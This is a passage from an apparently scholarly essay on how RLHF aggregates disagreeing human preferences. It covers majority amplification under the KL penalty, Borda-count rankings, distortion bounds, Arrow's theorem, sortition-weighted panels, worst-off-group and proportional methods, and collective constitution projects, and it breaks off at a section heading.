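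A defender of the premise can argue that when informed people still disagree after careful thought, no group, including a developer's staff and contractors, may simply assume that its own view should prevail. This doesn't require claiming that all views are equally good. The argument works better for abortion than for the marriage case, where the couple have a strong claim to decide for themselves whatever the majority thinks. Coyne therefore concedes that evaluators' authority has limits. But someone has to set those limits, and if the developer does, its own values influence the model again.

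**The people affected have a claim to be counted.** That claim becomes stronger as a product becomes harder to avoid. People don't usually have a right to vote on what a company makes, and Coyne thinks the developer's property rights largely settle matters of style, such as whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral. A newspaper's readers can't choose its editorials, but they can buy another paper. Someone who switches assistants may get much the same answers, because different models lean toward similar values, as Zhang and colleagues found. People who never chose the product, like the tenants whose landlord uses it, can't switch at all.

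If people have such a claim, quotas satisfy it only partly. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which proposes selecting evaluators by lottery under quotas, acknowledges that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values and don't provide full democratic legitimacy. People can also be counted without having power. Chasalow and Levy describe how the US Department of Agriculture once relied on volunteer farmers, chosen for their good judgment, to report on crops in their area. When their reports proved inaccurate, the department eventually moved to random samples of farms. The figures now covered farmers of every kind, but the farmers only supplied data and no longer spoke for their districts, and the government decided what to do with the results. Evaluators in a representative pool are in much the same position if the developer writes the questions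 and can ignore the answers.

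## What one reward does with disagreement

Even if a developer recruits a representative pool of evaluators and promises to follow their judgments, it must still choose what to do when they disagree. Suppose 55% of a country would like an assistant to argue for stricter gun laws when someone asks about them, and 45% would like it to set out both sides. The assistant could always give the majority's answer. It could give each answer in proportion to its support. Or it could always set out both sides, because the majority barely minds that and the minority strongly objects to the alternative. Each outcome fits a different aggregation rule, which is a way of turning many people's judgments into one training signal. Standard RLHF applies such a rule when it fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, so a developer can adopt that rule without considering any other.

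### Majorities grow

When the KL penalty is weak, training turns a majority preference among evaluators into a near-unanimous one in the policy. If 75% of evaluators prefer response A to response B, the gap between the two reward scores is ln 3. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response, the exact solution favors A by 3 to 1 when the penalty's weight, β, is 1, which matches the evaluators. At β = 0.1, it favors A by 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

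*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule for two responses. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by the share of evaluators who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, which in practice can be the 10th or 100th power. Even a slim majority grows under this rule. If 55% of evaluators prefer "begin" to "start" and the two words start out equally likely, a model trained to the exact solution with β at 0.1 writes "begin" 88% of the time.

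Even at β = 1, the policy matches the evaluators only if the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. If that model is nine times as likely to write B, the policy will write A in only 25% of cases, although 75% of evaluators prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse": the starting model favors one response so heavily that the policy stops producing the other. The paper reports collapse in experiments with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, so the problem also occurs in real training, which never reaches the exact solution.

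Amplification can please more users than matching the split in their preferences. If 75% of users prefer response A and the policy always writes A, 75% get the response they prefer. If it writes A 75% of the time, only 62.5% do (0.75² + 0.25²), because many people on both sides get the wrong one. A developer who wants to please as many users as possible on each prompt should therefore have the policy always give the majority's preferred response. But if the same people are in the minority on one prompt after another, they may never get the response they wanted.

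### When the majority's favorite loses

A reward model gives the majority's choice the higher score when there are only two responses, but it may not when there are three or more. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an evaluator prefers a response to one of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

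The Borda count is also an old voting rule. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favorite, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last. Suppose three evaluators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

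Evaluators prefer A to each rival by 3 to 2, but a reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs scores B about 0.3 above A. It therefore predicts that 58% of evaluators would pick B over A, when only 40% do. The error arises because each response has just one score. All five evaluators preferred B to C, but only three preferred A to C, so the best overall fit gives B a higher score than A. If the policy starts out equally likely to write A or B, training it with β at 0.1 makes it write B about 21 times as often as A.

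If the developer never samples C, A wins by 3 to 2. If A and B are equally common among the sampled responses, the winner depends on whether C makes up more than a fifth of them. The winner can therefore change even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also follows the Borda count. They give an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

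B's victory isn't obviously wrong, since no evaluator ranks B last and two of the five rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, which some developers might want. Shirali and colleagues call it "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favors the medium length, although either long or short summaries would satisfy users more on average. Whether that is mediocrity or a fair compromise is a matter of taste, but it is harder to defend letting the order of A and B depend on how often the model happened to write C.

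*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict this. Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF does follow majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the majority on each pair is then presumably one person, so the result gives little reason to expect the model to follow the wider population.

The Borda count also rewards lying. If two of A's three supporters claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 5 points and A wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. It probably matters little with paid contractors, who see pairs one at a time and have no stake in the winner. An organized group of volunteers on a public site would have more opportunity to vote this way.

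A developer can create this kind of disagreement by asking evaluators different questions. In a public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, evaluators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful response. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful response above the safe one on 3.7% of these prompts, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both parts, without labels showing which question the evaluator had answered, scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of the prompts, because a harmful response often looks more helpful than a refusal.

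### How strength of feeling gets lost

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not by how much. In the gun law example, suppose response A argues for stricter laws and B sets out both sides. Suppose also that the 55% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.55 for A and 0.945 for B, so B is much better for this population. But if people always pick the response they value more, A wins with 55% of the picks.

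Now suppose they choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Members of the majority are almost indifferent, so they pick A only 52.5% of the time. Members of the minority care more and pick A 26.9% of the time. Overall, A gets 41% of the picks and B wins. The usual model can therefore recover strength of feeling, but only because people sometimes pick the option they like less.

Data cleaning can therefore change whether A or B wins. If the developer asked everyone the same question many times and kept each person's usual answer, A would win again with 55%. Dropping the least consistent evaluators would instead help B, because most of those dropped would be A's lukewarm supporters.

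Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the loss would do harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on the choices of its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. If mentioning the grants loses 1 point of value for each of 80% of customers and gains 20 points for each of the other 20%, the average gain is 3.2 points, but customers who always choose the answer they value more will reject the mention by 80% to 20%.

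How consistently people choose isn't a dependable measure of how much they care. A British reader may pick "colour" over "color" every time and hardly care, while a patient may waver between two treatments because the decision matters so much. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that a developer would need to know in advance how inconsistency relates to strength of preference, and usually can't check. They also prove that a closely related noise model, in which the odds of picking A over B equal the ratio of their values, can still lead to poor results.

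Even if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, strong preferences count for less than they should, because the probability of picking a response can't exceed 100%. Suppose 30% of people value A 6 points above B, and 70% value B 1 point above A. A leads by 1.1 points on average but gets only 48.8% of the picks. It would get the same share if everyone valued B 0.05 points above A, so no method can tell from the comparisons alone which response is better on average. Shirali and colleagues prove this in general for two or more types of people whose comparisons are anonymous. The problem eases if the developer records who made each comparison, which also makes it possible to use methods that change the aggregation rule.

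Some developers ask how strongly evaluators feel. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his textbook, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models. He says almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley–Terry loss. Keeping the full ratings would help, although one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and evaluators who learned that strong answers count for more could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

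### How much satisfaction can go missing

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the highest average value any permitted policy could give users, divided by the average value the method's policy gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get half the value they could have had.

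Their results assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own. A number s, the same for everyone, sets how sharply people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) They consider one prompt at a time and let the number of comparisons grow without limit. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

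$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

If people pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With s at 4.6, 18.7% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special response and the majority leans only mildly against it, so it wins half its comparisons, as does every other response. But the special response is worth 0.187 on average, and the others 0.081. A method that relies only on these evenly split comparisons can't find the special response, and users get less than half the value they could have had.

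One alternative to RLHF, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in evaluators' comparisons. RLHF does worse, with a distortion above 2.34 but at most 2.34² (about 5.5) when there is no limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model. With such a limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s.

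That exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses evaluators compare and the responses the policy can realistically produce. Suppose evaluators mostly compare responses A and B with a third response, C, which the starting model almost never writes. Most people love C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. The scores of A and B then depend on how each did against C, and B can score higher because the minority firmly prefers it to C. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, so training favors B over A, even though most people prefer A.

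InstructGPT was quite different, because its evaluators mostly ranked responses from the supervised model that reinforcement learning started from. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be in that case. A developer that reuses comparisons of another model's responses has more reason to worry, and if it picks the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a follow-up whose subtitle, "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", suggests a milder conclusion.

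Worst cases are also a poor guide to ordinary ones. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one firm choice per person, then applied Nash learning to find a single mixture of coffees for everyone. The worst-off of six overlapping groups could have had 1.28 times as much value from the best mixture for that group alone. That loss is far from ruinous, but serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, lowered the figure to 1.12. Training on everyone's choices raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off.

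### When nobody disagrees

Comparisons can mislead even if all evaluators share the same values. Suppose a model can either answer arithmetic problems directly or check its work first, but must use the same approach on all of them because the hard problems can't be identified in advance. On nine problems in ten, the direct answer is correct and shorter, so it is worth 1 and the checked answer 0.95. On the tenth, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the checked answer is still worth 0.95. Checking is worth more on average (0.95 against 0.9), but it loses nine comparisons out of ten.

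Zhao and colleagues built their theorem on this idea. In their analogy, the voters are prompts and the candidates are the strategies a model learned in pretraining. They assume unlimited, error-free comparisons, collected during training on whatever responses the developer chooses, and a model that faces far more kinds of prompts than it can tell apart. Under these assumptions, for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some set of values for which the trained model falls well short of the best it could have become. The guaranteed shortfall is a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so a hundred times as many strategies makes it ten times as large. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a similar argument to reach the weaker conclusion that no method using only comparisons can always find the best model, because comparisons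 don't show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

Both statements describe what can happen, and Zhao and colleagues offer evidence that something like it does. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and paired two correct answers to each, one of which backtracked to check its own steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model standing in for a human evaluator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. A person might well do the same, and reasonably, since both answers were correct. Over many questions, though, such choices would train a model not to backtrack, even though backtracking helps when it has made a mistake.

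Adding a small number of numerical ratings to the comparisons appears to remedy this. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that these ratings keep the shortfall below a fixed factor however many strategies there are. The ratings have to reflect real value, though, which is hard to ensure.

### Where Arrow's theorem applies

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem that writers on AI often cite. Lambert's one-line version is that no voting rule can satisfy a few basic fairness criteria. The exact conditions matter more than that suggests. Arrow considered rules that take everyone's full ranking of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and produce one collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

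- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the outcome.

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons produces one ranking of the responses to a prompt, so it has to break one of these conditions for some pool of evaluators. It breaks the condition about A and B, as in the example where removing C changed the five evaluators' winner. Deciding each pair by majority would satisfy that condition but might not produce a ranking. If three people rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of evaluators grows. This must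 depend on how their preferences are spread, because a pool of any size has no cycle if more than half of it shares one ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two responses, because majority rule then satisfies every condition. It also doesn't apply when preferences follow certain patterns. For example, if everyone has an ideal summary length and likes summaries less the further they are from it, majorities never form a cycle. The theorem also covers only rankings. If people instead rated responses on a scale that meant the same thing to everyone, averaging the ratings would satisfy all the conditions. A developer can also avoid needing one collective ranking by giving different responses to different people.

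Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often an aggregation rule will go wrong, or that all rules are equally bad. It also doesn't directly cover noisy choices, although Shirali and colleagues use a strengthened version of it in one proof that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average value.

### Prompts that divide few people, and answers that take no side

How much this matters depends on how often people disagree. Contested prompts were rare in InstructGPT's tests. When everyone has the same favorite response, majority rule, the Borda count and the average all select it. Similarly, Brodkey and colleagues prove that under methods like theirs, a group's distortion approaches 1 if almost all its members share a favorite that the policy is free to choose.

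That is a good answer for recipes and tax forms, but less good for tone and length, on which people differ even when the prompt is dull, though little is usually at stake. Some prompts are also still contested. If an assistant answers a billion messages a day and 0.8% of them ask for a moral judgment, the share in InstructGPT's tests, the same aggregation rule applies to 8 million answers a day.

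A model can also avoid taking sides by presenting several views in one response. This can work well, but training will favor such responses only if evaluators prefer them. In the gun-law example, the response that sets out both sides wins only if the majority chooses inconsistently enough to show that its preference is weak. If everyone chooses firmly, that response loses by 55% to 45%, and with β at 0.1 the policy writes it only 12% of the time. The developer could tell evaluators to prefer balance on contested subjects, but that would overrule the 55%, perhaps rightly, and the developer would have to decide which subjects are contested. Many people would object to a balanced answer about whether vaccines cause autism. Other disputes, such as whether the assistant should tell a particular joke, have no middle position.

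## Ways to make the training signal more representative

Besides the aggregation rule, a developer can change whose judgments count, which responses people see and what it asks them, but fixing one of these doesn't fix the others.

### Choosing evaluators by lot

Organizers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, drawing lots under quotas so that the members resemble the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by Sana, Wu and Wells, applied sortition to the participants in PRISM. It set quotas based on the US adult population for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel could differ from its share of the population by up to a tenth, so a group that makes up 20% of adults had to fill 18% to 22% of the panel. The largest panel that PRISM's 1,394 usable participants could fill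 under these rules had 145 members.

Many panels meet the quotas, so an algorithm gives each one a probability of being drawn. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest individual chance of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. People with the same recorded traits have the same chance.

Suppose a developer must draw a panel of ten graduates and ten non-graduates from a pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Each graduate has a 12.5% chance of selection, and each non-graduate has a 50% chance. The developer could train only on the comparisons made by one such panel, which Sana and colleagues call a hard panel. It could instead use a soft panel, which keeps all 100 people but weights each by their chance of selection, so a non-graduate counts four times as much as a graduate. Unequal weights reduce precision, and by the usual formula for weighted samples,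 these 100 people provide about as much information as 64 with equal weights.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four versions of PRISM: the hard panel, the soft panel, all participants unweighted, and PRISM's own census-matched subset of 230 Americans. They tested the models against a 75-clause constitution for AI models that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers. At every size, the model trained on the hard panel ranked first, followed by those trained on the American subset, the soft panel and all of PRISM, and then the model with no preference training.

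The effects were modest. At 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's model beat the one trained on all of PRISM in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft panel's model did so in 52.0%. The soft figure is probably the better estimate of the quotas' effect. Sana and colleagues prove that the hard panel's training loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, equals the soft panel's loss. The two schemes therefore have the same target, so the hard panel's extra 10 points probably come from something other than representativeness. Even the soft panel's 2 points aren't purely due to the quotas, because its weights also stop people who made many comparisons from counting more than others.

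Repetition may explain the hard panel's lead. Every model received the same number of training steps, so the hard panel's model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the model trained on all of PRISM went through its 57,750 twice. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers trained a hard-panel model for fewer steps, but that model still went through its data about 12 times. These were base models that hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation, and the repetition may simply have made them better at it.

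The other explanation is luck in who was on the panel. With 145 people drawn at random, the split on an evenly divided question can easily be 8 points off. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel. Their margins of error are under 2 points, but they come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they measure how steady GPT-5.2's judgments were and not whether another panel would have done as well. A better test would train on several panels, and on several groups of 145 drawn without quotas. It would also use Americans, since only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States.

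A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and other panel sizes. It describes the correction as useful but dependent on the dataset, and the soft panel as more competitive when a hard panel would discard a lot of good data.

### Training for the worst-off group

A representative panel still needs a rule for its disagreements. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of evaluators, then train the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst:

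$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here r_u is the reward model of group u. In the gun-law example, 55% of people valued the one-sided answer at 1 and the balanced one at 0.9, while the other 45% valued them at 0 and 1. Without the KL penalty, the policy would write the balanced answer 91% of the time under this rule, which gives both groups an average of about 0.91. The calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes, so the result would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population. This protects small groups, but it also makes the choice of who counts as a group very important.

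In this method, the developer sets the number of groups, and each group has its own reward model. An algorithm assigns each evaluator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the evaluators assigned to it, and repeats. The algorithm was tested on 60 evaluators simulated by GPT-4, half with one set of preferences and half with another. It grouped them all correctly after four rounds, though real people rarely divide so clearly.

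Chakraborty and colleagues show that ordinary training can fail a minority. When a simulated majority outnumbered the minority by 10 to 1, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Policies trained on such data beat the starting model 45% to 46% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 56% to 60% for the worst-off-group method. However, that method appears to have learned from an even mix of the two groups. When the single reward model was trained on an even mix, the worst-off-group method led by only 8, 2 and 3 points for the minority in three tests. Each test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain these leads. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that several reward models take a lot of computation to train.

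Evaluators' comparisons also can't establish which group is worst off. They fix only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model could turn the worst-off group into the best-off one. A developer could set a common zero, for example by making the starting model's responses average zero for every group, but the developer would then be deciding what counts as being badly served.

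Small groups also supply little data for training their own reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) have the groups share most of a reward model. Everyone's comparisons help train it to recognize traits in responses, such as correctness or brevity, and each group has its own weights for those traits. If the majority and the minority both care about correct answers, the majority's data helps the model recognize them for both groups. According to the researchers' theory, the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That seems too optimistic, because only a group's own members can show how much weight it gives each trait.

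They tested this on school math problems with simulated groups. The majority wanted short answers, the minority wanted detailed step-by-step explanations, and both wanted correct results. When the minority supplied 5% of the data, the shared method scored 0.288 by the minority's standards, compared with 0.137 for separate reward models. The shared method also did better at 1% and 10%, but worse at 15% and 20%. Separate reward models scored higher with a 1% minority (0.239) than with a 5% minority, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Mukherjee and colleagues assume the developer already knows which group each evaluator belongs to.

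### Proportional answers and separate rewards

A developer may instead want each view to appear as often as people hold it. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues define a group as everyone with the same favorite response, and aim for a policy that produces each response as often as people rank it first. They don't need to know who made each comparison, but they have to estimate each group's size.

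Anyone whose favorite is response A will choose it over every rival, so the share of people who rank A first can't exceed the share who choose A over its strongest rival. The method calculates this upper limit for each response and has the policy write the responses in proportion to their limits. Of the five evaluators from earlier, three ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. A gets 60% against either rival, B gets 40% against A, and C gets 0% against B. The policy therefore writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, which exactly matches the share of evaluators who rank each first, whereas ordinary RLHF would favor B.

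The method can't always give every group its fair share. Suppose half of the evaluators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Evaluators would then split evenly on every pair, so the policy would write each response a third of the time, although B is nobody's favorite. The method can't do better, because evaluators would also split evenly on every pair if half ranked the responses B, A, C and half C, A, B, and then A would be nobody's favorite. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible responses, no method based only on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its fair share, which is a fifth when there are ten responses.

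Proportionality also reduces average satisfaction. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, Kim and colleagues' method gave every group at least 49% of its fair share, while RLHF gave some groups nothing. But the method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. Kim and colleagues also trained a language model on judgments simulated by GPT-4.1. When the simulated groups wanted different styles, the worst-served group got 50% of its fair share, compared with 38% under DPO. When they wanted different levels of expertise, it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. Developers can adjust a setting to trade proportionality for more majority wins.

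A proportional policy can also seem arbitrary to a user. Someone who asks about gun laws gets one answer, chosen by chance, and never sees that the answers are proportional across thousands of conversations.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several reward functions, each with its own policy. If 70% of people prefer A to B, about 70% of the reward functions should too. The method doesn't require sorting people into groups or recording who made each comparison, but it does require these percentages, and most datasets have only one judgment per pair. The percentages also can't show which opinions the same people hold, as in the evenly split example, so a reward function might combine views that no real person holds together. The developer still has to decide which policy responds to which user.

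A reward model can even represent a single person. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), these personal reward models vote as a jury. In preliminary tests with PRISM and simulated evaluators, the choice of jury members and voting rule could change the outcome substantially, particularly when the members' preferences differed. Voting therefore still leaves the problem of how to combine different people's preferences.

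A developer could avoid the vote by giving each user a model trained on their own preferences. That takes a lot of data from each person, and PRISM has a median of only 19 comparisons per participant. Personalization is also a poor solution when the answer affects other people, such as the tenants a landlord writes to.

These methods give the developer different amounts of control over the groups:

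| Method | How people come to be grouped |
|---|---|
| Sortition | The developer chooses the traits, and people report their own |
| Worst-off-group reward | The developer sets the number of groups, and an algorithm sorts people by their choices |
| Shared traits | The developer assigns people to groups in advance |
| Proportional answers | People with the same favorite response form a group |
| Set of reward functions | There are no groups |
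| Personal reward models | Each person stands alone, but the developer chooses the jury |

### Offering a wider choice

Evaluators can't choose a response they aren't shown, such as a religious reply to someone struggling with a loss. To see how much models leave out, Zhang and colleagues compared 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with 21 language models. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, they prepared one balanced response and two from opposite ends of a value scale. Most of the scales came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that values around the world differ mainly in whether they are secular or traditional and whether they emphasize self-expression or economic and physical security. Participants chose among these three responses and an ordinary one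 from Llama.

In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The models' own English answers were almost all secular and favored self-expression. The contrast is probably somewhat overstated, because the main analysis leaves out cases where participants chose the ordinary Llama response, and most people's average choices were near the middle. Even so, the models' answers covered a much narrower range than people's choices did.

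Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", so that each response made a similar one less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. This worked better than using more models or making their word choices more random, neither of which solved the problem.

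To test whether this helped training, they had GPT-4o stand in for an evaluator who always preferred one end of a scale. Llama models trained on its choices among PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, beat their untrained versions about as often as expected by chance. Models trained on its choices from the more varied sets won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and real people are less single-minded, so these results show what models can learn from a varied set under ideal conditions. The effect was still large. Reweighting evaluators by sortition gained only 2 points, though in a different test.

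Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect a public dataset called Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. About two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinion splits on them and use the data to test methods that need percentages.

Varied responses can reveal disagreement among evaluators, but they don't resolve it. If 60% of evaluators choose the secular reply to a grieving user, training with a single reward and a weak KL penalty will still favor that reply. Someone also has to decide which kinds of variety matter. For example, a model told to show diverse values might write religious and secular replies but never a blunt one.

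### Asking people for principles and reasons

A comparison records which response someone chose but not why. Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow. An early example is the constitution that Sana and colleagues used as a test. They report that about 1,000 US adults, chosen to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, proposed rules and voted on one another's. Anthropic researchers and their partners published the project in 2024 as *Collective Constitutional AI*. Unlike a comparison, a written rule can apply to prompts that nobody has judged, and other people can read it and object.

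The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person and 34 per statement. The typical participant therefore voted on about 3% of the statements. With 34 votes, the margin of error for an evenly divided statement is about 17 percentage points, even if the voters are a random sample. General rules can also hide disagreement about specific cases. Nearly everyone may vote for a rule that AI should be fair, then disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is fair.

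OpenAI instead asked people to judge cases, and then tried to derive rules from their judgments. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Three of the four responses were written to reflect different opinions, so this study also gave people a wider choice than usual.

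OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect what it had learned people like rather than support for the Spec.

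The researchers then turned disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one version, a model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against the reasons participants had given. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

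A company has reasons to keep a veto. Participants judged single conversations and weren't asked to consider broader effects, such as whether a permissive rule on political persuasion would make mass manipulation easier. But that is also a reason to give participants more information and time to deliberate, which OpenAI says future work needs.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses a second dataset from the same study to examine the reasons behind people's rankings. After ranking the responses, participants rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the answer should give arguments on both sides, and another is that it should take a clear, one-sided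 stance.

The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while a distilled version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible ones for each prompt. The distilled version is easier to use but less representative, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it and another that it should give relevant Islamic context, but the distilled version includes neither.

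Even the full version has to combine people's ratings when it scores a response. It multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so sixteen raters count only twice as much as one. Criteria that participants added were rated only by the person who wrote them, so a single 10 has the same weight as an average of 5 from 16 people. This weighting gives unusual views more influence than an ordinary average would, but it may also favor people who write many criteria or use extreme ratings.

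To test the scores, 982 people, including 297 new participants, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the full version of the scores matched the combined order on 75% of pairs, and the distilled version on 76%. Chance would give 50% on both measures. Agreement with the combined rankings is higher because combining averages out differences between people. If people split 72 to 28 on every pair, for example, scores that matched the majority on 75% of pairs would match individuals 61% of the time.

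The distilled version's 0.76 comes from comparing its scores with the crowd's average ranking, which mostly reflects the dominant view. Losing a criterion that matters only to a minority can leave that result unchanged, and may even raise it, so the 0.76 doesn't show that little was lost in distilling. A better test would measure how well each version predicts the rankings of people who disagree with the crowd.

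## What a reliable judgment costs

Most ways of making training more representative need more human judgments than ordinary RLHF does, and no developer can buy as many as it would like. A developer's capacity is the number of reliable judgments it can get per unit of time and money. A judgment is reliable if it is correct or, on a matter of preference, if the evaluator would make it again.

The cost of one reliable judgment is roughly

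$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{price of an hour} \times \text{hours per judgment} \times \text{judgments combined}}{\text{share of the work kept}}$$

Suppose an evaluator costs $20 an hour and takes two minutes per comparison, or 67 cents each. If each evaluator is right 70% of the time, reaching 90% accuracy takes a majority vote of nine independent evaluators, which raises the cost to $6 per judgment. If the developer then discards a sixth of the judgments, each one kept costs $7.20. This calculation assumes that evaluators are available, but a specialist may have no hours to sell at any price.

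### Simple comparisons

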